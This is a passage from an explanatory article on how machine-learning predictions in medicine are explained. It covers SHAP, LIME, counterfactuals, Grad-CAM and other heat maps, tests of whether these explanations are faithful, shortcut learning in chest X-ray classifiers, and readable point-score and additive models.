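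Neither set of numbers adds up to 36. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, lists this as a weakness because a user cannot check whether a LIME explanation is complete. The guide also warns that a simple formula may misrepresent a model whose output changes abruptly. It still recommends LIME as a quick way to explain a single prediction when Shapley values would take too long to compute.

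*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a sepsis project in which developers applied LIME to a random forest. Physicians ranked the most important inputs themselves before seeing LIME's list. This is a sensible way to test whether the list is plausible to physicians, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

### Counterfactual and abductive explanations

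A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different result. For the sepsis patient, a normal lactate would have lowered the predicted risk to 11% and a normal blood pressure would have lowered it to 19%, so either would have prevented the alert. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation, in which people are told how different data would have changed their result.

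Counterfactuals are easy to verify because anyone with access to the model can run the changed record and check the output. But a real record usually has many counterfactuals, and the developer has to decide which to show. Doctors may also mistake them for medical advice. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. This describes the model, which has no information about what happens when a doctor lowers someone's cholesterol.

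Counterfactuals are harder to produce for signals than for tables of laboratory values. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) generated them for electrocardiograms (ECGs) by replacing parts of a recording with matching parts from typical patients in another diagnostic class. The share of valid results, meaning those that changed the model's classification as intended, was 98.9% for heart attacks but only 13.2% for hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). The method was designed to alter as little as possible but still changed 78% of the signal, so a cardiologist would have to compare most of the original and altered recordings to find the reason for a diagnosis.

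In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision. Any other patient with the same values for those features gets the same decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. This is the reverse of a counterfactual, which identifies changes that would alter the decision.

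One way to find such a set is to start with all the findings and try dropping them one by one. In the sepsis example, the risk is 46% or 38%, depending on temperature. Both are above the threshold, so the software can drop fever. If it then drops blood pressure, the risk could be as low as 11%, so blood pressure has to stay. Lactate also has to stay, since the risk without it could be as low as 7%. The explanation is therefore "raised lactate and low blood pressure". These two findings keep the risk above the threshold whatever the temperature, a guarantee that neither SHAP nor LIME can provide.

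The guarantee has drawbacks because the software has to rule out every possible exception. Sonna and Grastien worked with small models and converted all measurements into yes-or-no features. With exact measurements, an explanation such as "lactate 4.1 and systolic pressure 84" would hold only for patients with exactly those values. The software may also keep extra findings in the explanation just to exclude combinations that no real patient has. One remedy Sonna and Grastien describe is to add background knowledge from the training data, so that impossible patients don't count as exceptions.

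### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose the hospital adds a second blood-pressure reading to the score, and it always agrees with the first. The patient is the same and the prediction is still 46%. Knowing both readings gives the model no more information than knowing one. The SHAP shares change anyway:

| Input | One reading | Two separate readings | Two readings as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
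| Lactate | 18 | 20.3 | 18 |
| Fever | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blood pressure | 13 | 5.3 and 5.3 | 13 |

Each reading gets credit only in orders where it comes before the other, because the second one adds nothing. Blood pressure now looks about as unimportant as fever. Together, the two readings get only 10.7 points, because 2.3 points have moved to lactate.

Hospital records contain many overlapping inputs, such as systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, or several lactate values from the same day. Mozolewski and colleagues cite earlier work that found both SHAP and LIME unreliable when biomedical signals are strongly correlated. A developer who adds more measurements of an organ could make that organ seem less important in the explanation the doctor sees.

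The usual remedy is to group related inputs, so that the calculation reveals both blood-pressure readings at once. This restores the 13 points, but only if the developer forms the group before calculating the shares. Adding up the separate shares afterwards gives 10.7. The developer also has to judge which inputs belong together. Two readings from the same arm clearly do, but it's less clear for lactate and blood pressure, which often get worse together in a patient with shock.

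Overlap between inputs can also make explanation methods contradict one another. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this can happen even when an input enters the model as a plain term in a sum. It proposes searching for regions of the data, in effect types of patient, where the explanations agree.

### The choice of comparison patients

SHAP explains why a model's output for a patient differs from its average output for a comparison group, so the explanation depends on the group. In the earlier two-input sepsis formula, z is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.04 for heart rate and 1.2 for lactate. Each input's Shapley share is therefore its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the group's average.

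When a patient with a heart rate of 118 and a lactate of 4.1 is compared with healthy people, who average 80 and 1.0, lactate contributes 3.72 and heart rate 1.52. When the same patient is compared with intensive-care patients, who average 110 and 3.9, lactate contributes 0.24 and heart rate 0.32. The deciding input changes from lactate to heart rate, although the patient and the formula are the same.

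Both answers are valid. The first explains why this patient scores higher than a healthy person, and the second explains why she scores higher than another hospital patient. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the comparison group as part of what SHAP computes rather than a technical detail. So a screen showing SHAP values should also state the comparison group, and the developer should choose one that matches the question doctors have.

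The software usually fills in the unknown inputs with values from comparison patients and keeps the patient's own values for the rest. This can also produce unrealistic records, such as one that combines a blood pressure typical of shock with a normal lactate, or even one with a diastolic pressure higher than the systolic. The model has never learned from such patients, so its output for them may be meaningless, but that output still affects the shares. LIME's altered copies have the same weakness.

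Developers can avoid unrealistic combinations of values by drawing the missing values only from comparison patients who resemble the real one. This requires a good estimate of which values occur together, which is difficult to get with many inputs and few patients. This method can also give some credit to an input that the model ignores, if that input is correlated with one it uses. Some researchers prefer to accept the unrealistic combinations because they think an explanation should describe the model, even where the model behaves oddly.

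A related criticism is that attribution methods give shares to inputs that have nothing to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews research on "suppressor" variables, which help a model only by cancelling out noise in another input. Suppose a laboratory's lactate readings are too high whenever a sample arrives warm, and the model has learned to correct for this using the sample's temperature. The temperature gets a share even though it is unrelated to sepsis. According to the review, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give importance to such variables. The explanation is still faithful, because the model does use the temperature, but it misleads a doctor who reads it as a list of signs of sepsis.

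### How often methods agree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. They found that 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026).

Clinical studies that compared SHAP and LIME have found everything from almost no agreement to complete agreement:

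- In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, researchers compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled among patients. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.
- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs. The average was 4 for a random forest but only 2.5 for logistic regression, which is the same type of model as the two-input sepsis formula.
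- *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of electrical signals from the eyes, found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 for three models that combine many decision trees, but 0.24 for a single tree.
- In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods put the same three inputs at the top: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age.

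The methods agreed less on the simpler models in the hepatitis and eye-signal studies. A doctor could read a single tree or a logistic regression directly, so the low agreement must come at least partly from the explanation methods and how the researchers compared them. For example, the eye-signal study compared LIME explanations of selected samples with SHAP rankings for the whole data set, which could differ even if both were accurate. The heart-failure study also compared overall rankings, so its complete agreement doesn't show that the methods would agree about a particular patient.

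Defenders of attribution methods say that many reported disagreements between the methods are not real. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out three checks for comparing two methods. The first is whether both explain the same output in the same units and with the same inputs. The second is whether they use the same comparison group and fill in missing inputs the same way. The third is how much error each method's approximation adds. The methods substantively disagree only if differences remain after these checks.

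This is a good rule for researchers, and it would probably explain much of the variation in the clinical studies, but it doesn't help the doctor much. If one product displays "lactate" and another displays "blood pressure" for the same patient and risk, she is unlikely to know that the two lists answer different questions unless the manufacturers label them.

### Reruns and retrained models

Running SHAP twice on the same patient and model can also produce different lists of inputs, because the software usually takes a random sample of comparison patients. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case on four data sets, including one with 392 records for predicting diabetes. They used samples of 100 comparison records, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials.

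With one type of neural network, the top three inputs for the diabetes cases differed between runs by more than a reference level in 30% of comparisons. The researchers derived that level from randomly disturbed rankings. The most important input was much steadier and kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs, but on a larger set of credit records it did so in only 70%. Explanations also changed for cases in which the model was very confident.

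The underlying numbers changed only slightly. Rankings change easily when several inputs have almost equal shares, as fever (5) and the two blood-pressure readings (5.3 each) do in the sepsis example. A screen that lists only the top three inputs doesn't show how close the fourth was.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting the spread. A larger comparison sample also helps, but takes longer. Replacing the sample with a few typical records makes the results much more repeatable, but they can still differ from the explanation the developer intended. On the credit data, the top three inputs usually differed from those that SHAP gave with the full comparison group.

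Explanations also vary when a model is retrained. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten neural networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, using the same recordings but different random starting numbers. All nine groups of networks performed very well, with average AUCs above 0.95. The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods, which marked the points of each heartbeat that had influenced the diagnosis. For most methods, the average correlation between explanations from networks with different starting numbers was between 0.41 and 0.65.

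The pattern also appears outside ECGs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 data sets. At least one of the top three inputs differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and all three differed in 8%. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) found that three ways of building a model from the same genetic data led to three different patterns of explanation. One of the three, which combined many decision trees, gave nearly the same explanation every time.

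A strong defence of these methods is that the models really are different, so faithful explanations of them should differ too. But this also limits what a doctor can learn from the explanations, because "lactate decided this score" is a fact about one trained network. Another network with the same accuracy and the same score might have relied on blood pressure.

Several clinical studies report much greater stability. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, researchers randomly resampled data from 165 children 100 times, and the same five inputs ranked at the top in 98 to 100 of the resamples. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, a study of nerve pain after shingles, found that the importance of each input typically varied by less than 3% across 100 random splits of the data.

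These results are averages over all patients, which vary less than explanations of single predictions. Lactate could be the most important input on average in every run even if its rank for a particular patient changes between runs. Stable rankings also don't show that a model predicts well. In *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, the five most important inputs were the same in 98.3% of resamples, but the model predicted hospital readmission with an AUC of only 0.68.

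### A mathematical limit

Better software could reduce some of these problems, but it cannot remove a limit proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024). The limit applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's responses along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

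Doctors might well ask what the model would do if an input were a little different. The theorem shows that for flexible models such as neural networks, no test based only on the shares is guaranteed to answer this better than guessing. The test's specificity can be no higher than 1 minus its sensitivity. For example, a test that correctly recognises 80% of the models that respond to an input would wrongly flag at least 80% of those that don't.

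Suppose two sepsis models use lactate as their only input, and both give a patient a risk of 46% and the comparison group an average of 10%. Completeness requires the inputs' shares to add up to the difference, so lactate's share is 36 points in both models. But around the patient's value, the risk may still be rising with lactate in the first model, while in the second it may have peaked and begun to fall. The doctor therefore can't tell from the share whether a slightly lower lactate would lower the score or raise it. Similarly, an input with a share of zero may still affect the score.

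Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a cancer study in which researchers used Shapley values to decide which entry criteria for clinical trials could be relaxed. The researchers took a value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, but a criterion can affect survival and still have a value close to zero.

The theorem describes the worst case over all models that a flexible design allows, so explanation methods might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs the model was insensitive to. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

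The theorem doesn't rule out using SHAP to divide a risk among its inputs. The shares still add up, and the method isn't meant to predict the effect of changing an input. But a list headed "reasons for this score" may lead doctors to think it does.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide what the user wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. To show how the sepsis score depends on lactate, the software could compute the score for 20 lactate values around the patient's own and plot the results. This answers the question directly and takes little computing time. But it covers only one input at a time, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, any of which might have a combined effect as important as that of lactate and blood pressure.

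## Heat maps over medical images

For the chest X-ray classifier, developers put the result of the calculation back onto the X-ray as a heat map. A ranked list of inputs would be useless here because no doctor can reason about a single pixel. The German experts hoped that heat maps would give clues about where a recommendation comes from. The quality of these clues depends on how the software computes the map, and three methods are common.

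### Gradients, covered patches and Grad-CAM

The simplest method computes a gradient for every pixel, which is how much the pneumonia score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large gradients appear hot. Machine-learning software already computes gradients to train networks, so it can compute the gradients for all 50,176 pixels in one backward pass.

Gradient maps take little compute but are hard to read. They often look like scattered speckles, and they measure how sensitive the classifier's score is to each pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. If the classifier is almost certain, small changes to the image may hardly affect its output, so the map can show little heat over an obvious pneumonia. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* adds that these maps do not show whether a pixel supports or contradicts the diagnosis.

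Occlusion produces a heat map through a kind of experiment. The software covers one patch of the X-ray with grey, runs the classifier again and records how much the predicted probability changes. If covering a patch in the lower left lung reduces the probability of pneumonia from 0.91 to 0.55, that patch gets a value of 0.36 on the map. The software then uncovers the patch and does the same for the next one.

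Making an occlusion-based heat map requires running the model many times. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of heat maps from medical image models, needed 256 runs per case. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied the method to lung cancer screening and describes the computing load as feasible because the study had only 20 images.

Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and either lung alone would be enough for the classifier to detect it. Covering just one lung barely changes the output, so both look unimportant. An X-ray with a grey square is also as unrealistic as the altered patient records that SHAP and LIME use, so the square itself may affect the output.

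Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the dominant method in medical imaging. Elangovan and Ting attribute this to historical convention rather than evidence that it suits the networks in use. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. The first layers detect edges and spots, while the last ones can detect patterns more like parts of objects.

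Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer:

1. The software runs the X-ray through the classifier and saves the feature maps.
2. For every square of every feature map, it computes how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in that square rose slightly.
3. It averages these gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together.
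5. It sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray.

In symbols, with A_k for the k-th feature map and α_k for its weight:

```
α_k  = average over all squares of  ∂(score) / ∂A_k

heat = max(0, α_1 × A_1 + α_2 × A_2 + α_3 × A_3 + ...)
```

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it produces maps that look much like occlusion maps with a small fraction of the computation.

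### A two-by-two example

A simple classifier might have three feature maps of four squares each. Map 1 has a 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. Map 2 has a 2 at the bottom right and a weight of 1. Map 3 has a 3 at the top right and a weight of −1, so its pattern counts against pneumonia.

```
0.5 × | 4  0 |  +  1 × | 0  0 |  −  1 × | 0  3 |  =  | 2  -3 |
      | 0  0 |         | 0  2 |         | 0  0 |     | 0   2 |

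After setting negative values to zero:   | 2  0 |

| 0  2 |
```

The doctor sees two equally warm squares and two blank ones. The bottom left is blank because the filters found nothing there. The top right is blank because its evidence, the strongest in the image, was against pneumonia. The values in the four squares add up to 1 before the last step and 4 after it, so the heat map makes the evidence look much more favorable to pneumonia than it was.

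Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted to find a chosen object in a photograph, such as a dog, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than that object. But a doctor deciding between pneumonia and heart failure also needs to know what evidence counted against pneumonia. A developer could show the negative values in a second colour.

The averaging in step 3 can also mislead. Map 1's weight of 0.5 could be the average of a gradient of 0 in the top left square and gradients of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 in the others. The top left would still look warm, even though a small change there would not affect the score. A variant called LayerCAM avoids this by keeping a separate gradient for each square.

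### Smooth patches from a coarse grid

A typical Grad-CAM calculation ends with a grid of 14 by 14 squares. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) points out that the software stretches this grid over an X-ray that usually measures about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each square covers roughly 20,000 pixels. If the X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, each square spans 2.5 centimetres of the patient's chest, which is wider than many lung nodules.

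The software fills the space between the squares' centres with weighted averages, so the doctor sees a soft-edged patch instead of squares. In the two-by-two example, the point halfway between the top squares gets a value of 1, and so does the exact centre of the image. The network computed neither value. The patch looks as if it follows the outline of something in the lung, but its shape comes from the averaging.

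The position of a patch is also uncertain because a number in a deep layer depends on a much larger area of the X-ray than the square it belongs to. The pixels that produced the number may lie some distance from the patch. Many programs also rescale each map so that its highest value is red, which gives a barely suspicious X-ray as red a patch as an obvious one.

### Attention weights in transformers

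Many newer imaging models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Every layer updates each description by mixing in information from the other patches, in proportions called *attention weights*.

Gradients and occlusion still work with a transformer, and developers can adapt Grad-CAM by arranging the patch descriptions in a grid. Displaying the attention weights is a tempting alternative because the model already computes them and their name suggests they show what the model attended to.

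However, an attention weight describes how much information passed from one patch to another, and later layers may not use that information or may treat it as evidence against the disease. A common vision transformer has 144 sets of attention weights (12 in each of 12 layers), and the developer has to decide how to combine them. If the model reports several findings at once, it uses the same attention weights for all of them, so the weights can't explain why it reported pneumonia and not fluid around the lung.

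Attention maps can look better than Grad-CAM maps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network that analysed three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper concluded that its transformer's attention maps gave better explanations.

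That conclusion may be right, but the rating tested how plausible the maps were, not how faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines the same type of transformer on breast scans, warns that a map can overlap a lesion merely because of the image's structure, how the software prepared it or the network's design. It also notes that earlier studies of transformer explanations in medical imaging had inconsistent results.

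### Tests with scrambled networks

One way to test a heat map's faithfulness is to replace the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers. The classifier can then no longer recognise anything, so a faithful heat map should change completely.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on a network that classifies everyday photographs and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

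Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its crisp maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. Its heat map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several layers of the network, but the positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. In a heat map of an X-ray, ribs and heart borders could appear in the same way and look like reasons for the AI's recommendation.

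In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images. The Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of each digit. The researchers found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

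People are not good at spotting unreliable heat maps by eye. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly as an explanation.

Arun and colleagues repeated the randomisation test on chest X-rays with eight methods. Five failed for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed again, and this time so did Guided Backpropagation. This difference may be due to the images or the pass mark. A method passed if its maps from the randomised network resembled the original maps less than its maps of two different X-rays normally resemble each other.

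A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for explaining what a model has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method could react to every change in the network and still tell the user nothing useful. The paper also describes a more direct test, in which the software starts with a blurred image and first restores the areas the map marks as hottest. If the map is faithful, the model's score should rise quickly.

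### Whether the heat falls on the disease

Another approach is to compare heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Arun and colleagues did this for 246 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how much of the marked area it covered and how little it highlighted elsewhere. For comparison, they scored a network trained to locate the disease and an "average" mask. They made the mask by overlaying all the outlines from the training and validation images, and used the same one for every patient.

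| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average mask beat seven of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM. The mask shows only where pneumonia usually occurs and contains no information about the individual patient. A heat map could therefore look plausible in most cases just by highlighting the lower lungs. XRAI, the only method that beat the average mask on both diseases, failed the randomisation test on both.

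The researchers also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the eight methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64 for pneumothorax. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98.

Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group outlined the same findings so that the researchers could measure how closely radiologists agree. Of the seven heat-map methods tested on three types of network, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists' outlines.

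They used two measures. *Overlap* is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The *hit rate* is how often the map's hottest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. A map can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one X-ray, the map for fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was nearly 30% lower. It did worst on lung lesions and, in general, on findings that were small or complex in shape, as one would expect from a coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

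The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show most clearly that an accurate classifier can come with a heat map that points to the wrong place. The classifier detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on its heat map lay on the device in only 36% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists.

Such a miss may mean that the classifier recognised the device from something else in the X-ray, in which case the map is faithful and has exposed a problem. It may also mean that the classifier used the device and the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell from the location of the heat which explanation is correct. The worst outcome they describe is that a hospital rejects a sound model because of a bad map.

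Heat map methods were not designed to outline disease. A classifier might recognise a pneumothorax from a short stretch of the lung's edge, and a faithful map would then cover only that stretch and score badly on overlap. Arun and colleagues accept that the methods were not meant for outlining disease, but point out that clinical researchers use them for it. If a doctor mainly wants to know where the disease is, a network trained to locate it works better, although its training images need the disease outlined by hand.

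### Results for newer models

These studies used networks that are now several years old, but newer or larger models do not reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared image models of different sizes, partly on X-rays of pneumothorax, and found that explanations from larger models were not consistently better at locating the relevant part of the image.

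Elangovan and Ting studied how heat maps change while a model is still learning. They trained three types of network to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and compared an early version of each with a later one. To exclude changes caused by better diagnoses, they used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks had classified correctly both times. They measured the overlap between the early and late heat maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM:

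| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did when measured with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 cases, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and only 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. All the final networks had AUCs above 0.99, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would not have noticed these differences in stability. After an update, its doctors could see the highlighted area move on an X-ray even though the classifier diagnosed it correctly both times. Elangovan and Ting want manufacturers to tell regulators which heat-map method they used, because a developer could otherwise report only the method that gave the better result.

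The most encouraging recent result comes from *Attention Without Grounding*, which combined three tests:

- whether the heat overlaps the radiologist's box more than it overlaps boxes that the researchers had shifted, moved far away or resized at random
- whether the heat lies inside radiologists' outlines, which came from the collection that Saporta and colleagues had released
- whether covering the hottest patches changes the model's output

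Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every vision-language model in the study failed at least one. Vision-language models take both images and text and can answer questions about a scan. These results suggest that heat maps can be informative for a specialised classifier but may mean little for a model that also writes text. The first test is especially useful given Arun and colleagues' result with the average mask, because it checks whether the heat is closer to the disease than a plausible guess would be.

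### Finding shortcuts

Heat maps are probably most useful to developers who suspect that a classifier has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but is not part of it. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM in this way on a model trained to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. The maps highlighted faces and hair, because most of the doctors in the training photographs were men and most of the nurses were women. A model retrained on a more balanced set did better on new photographs.

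Hospitals leave similar traces on X-rays. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 34% of the X-rays in their data from one New York hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% in data from the US National Institutes of Health. On the combined images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for predicting pneumonia. A network could recognise the hospital almost perfectly, and one heat map showed why, with a hot area over a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

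Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 in models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Their maps highlighted text markers and image borders as well as the lungs. They argued that testing a model at another hospital is not enough, since a shortcut may work there too. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* followed this advice. In its example scans, the model responded to hazy patches and nodules, which are plausible signs of COVID-19, but not to fluid around the lung or dense areas toward the patient's back. Developers can use a few examples like these to choose specific behaviors to test, but not to establish what a model does in general.

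A marker is easy to spot because it is small and should play no part in a diagnosis. Anyone can then erase it from the image and run the classifier again. If the predicted probability of pneumonia drops, the classifier was relying on the marker.

A cue spread over the whole image is much harder to find with a heat map. One hospital's X-rays may be slightly brighter or blurrier than another's, and a classifier can use this difference without relying on any particular spot. A heat map can only show locations, so it might highlight the lungs or nothing in particular.

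Adebayo and a different group of colleagues tested this in 2022 by adding artificial shortcuts to training images, including hand X-rays, so that they could be sure the models relied on a shortcut. They then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was a blurred background rather than a visible tag. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use, which could lead a developer to spend time correcting a nonexistent fault.

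Heat maps also fail when the shortcut lies inside the right region. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air escape. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain, and a classifier can learn to recognise the tube. The tube runs through the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so a smooth patch of heat over it looks like a correct explanation. In a 2020 study by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one, who most need a diagnosis.

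Researchers still treat heat in the right place as evidence that a model is sound. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for 16 scans that the model classified correctly and with the most confidence, eight with cancer and eight without. In the cancer cases, the heat was mostly over the central prostate and pelvis, which the paper takes as support for the model having learned clinically relevant features, not artifacts. The maps make it less likely that the model relied on something at the edge of the image, but they can't rule out a shortcut within the pelvis. The cases in which the model was most confident are also the least likely to show where it goes wrong.

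Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem with the drains without using a heat map. A radiologist recorded which X-rays contained a drain, and the researchers compared the classifier's performance on the two groups. This method gives a clear answer, but someone first has to suspect that drains affect the classifier.

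## Readable models and language models that write their reasons

A developer can avoid the problems of SHAP and heat maps by using a readable model, which needs no separate explanation. A hospital can also ask a language model, a neural network that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, to give reasons with its answer. Those reasons are easy to read, but they are also output from the network and may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

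### Point scores and curves

The simplest readable models in medicine are point scores. Doctors have developed hundreds of them, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A point score for sepsis might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Lactate above 2 | 1 |
| Lactate above 4 | 1 more |
| Heart rate above 90 | 1 |
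| Temperature above 38 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 1 |

Totals from 0 to 5 points correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The patient with a heart rate of 118 and a lactate of 4.1 gets 3 points, or 73%, if she has no fever and a normal blood pressure. The doctor can work this out mentally and adjust it. If the doctor knows that a panic attack is causing the patient's fast heart rate, he or she can leave out that point and read off 50%. Rudin considers this a major advantage when a decision depends on facts outside the database, because it is very hard to know how far to adjust a black box's score by hand.

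A developer can also learn the points from patient data. Rudin warns that the obvious method, fitting a formula like the two-input one and rounding its weights, tends to reduce accuracy. She prefers programs that search directly for the best whole-number points, though this is a much harder computing problem. Even a well-chosen score is crude. A heart rate of 91 gets the same point as one of 150, and a lactate of 1.9 gets no points.

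A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Each input has its own curve, and the heights of the curves at the patient's values add up to z, which the model converts into a risk in the same way as the two-input formula:

```
z = start + f1(lactate) + f2(heart rate) + f3(temperature) + ...
```

The curves can take any shape. The one for lactate might stay flat up to 2 and then climb, while the one for temperature might be high at both ends, since some patients with sepsis are abnormally cold. For this patient, the screen could show a starting value of −2.5, then +2.2 for lactate, +0.9 for heart rate and +0.3 for temperature. These add up to 0.9, which corresponds to a risk of 0.71. The list looks like SHAP output, but its values are the actual terms of the sum, so they don't change between runs. They still depend on a comparison group, because developers centre each curve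 so that it averages zero over the training patients.

A model with a separate curve for each input can't learn that raised lactate and low blood pressure are worse together. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) therefore adds a small number of two-input terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a coloured grid. The combination of lactate and blood pressure would then have its own line on the screen, whereas SHAP splits its effect between the two inputs.

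### The asthma rule

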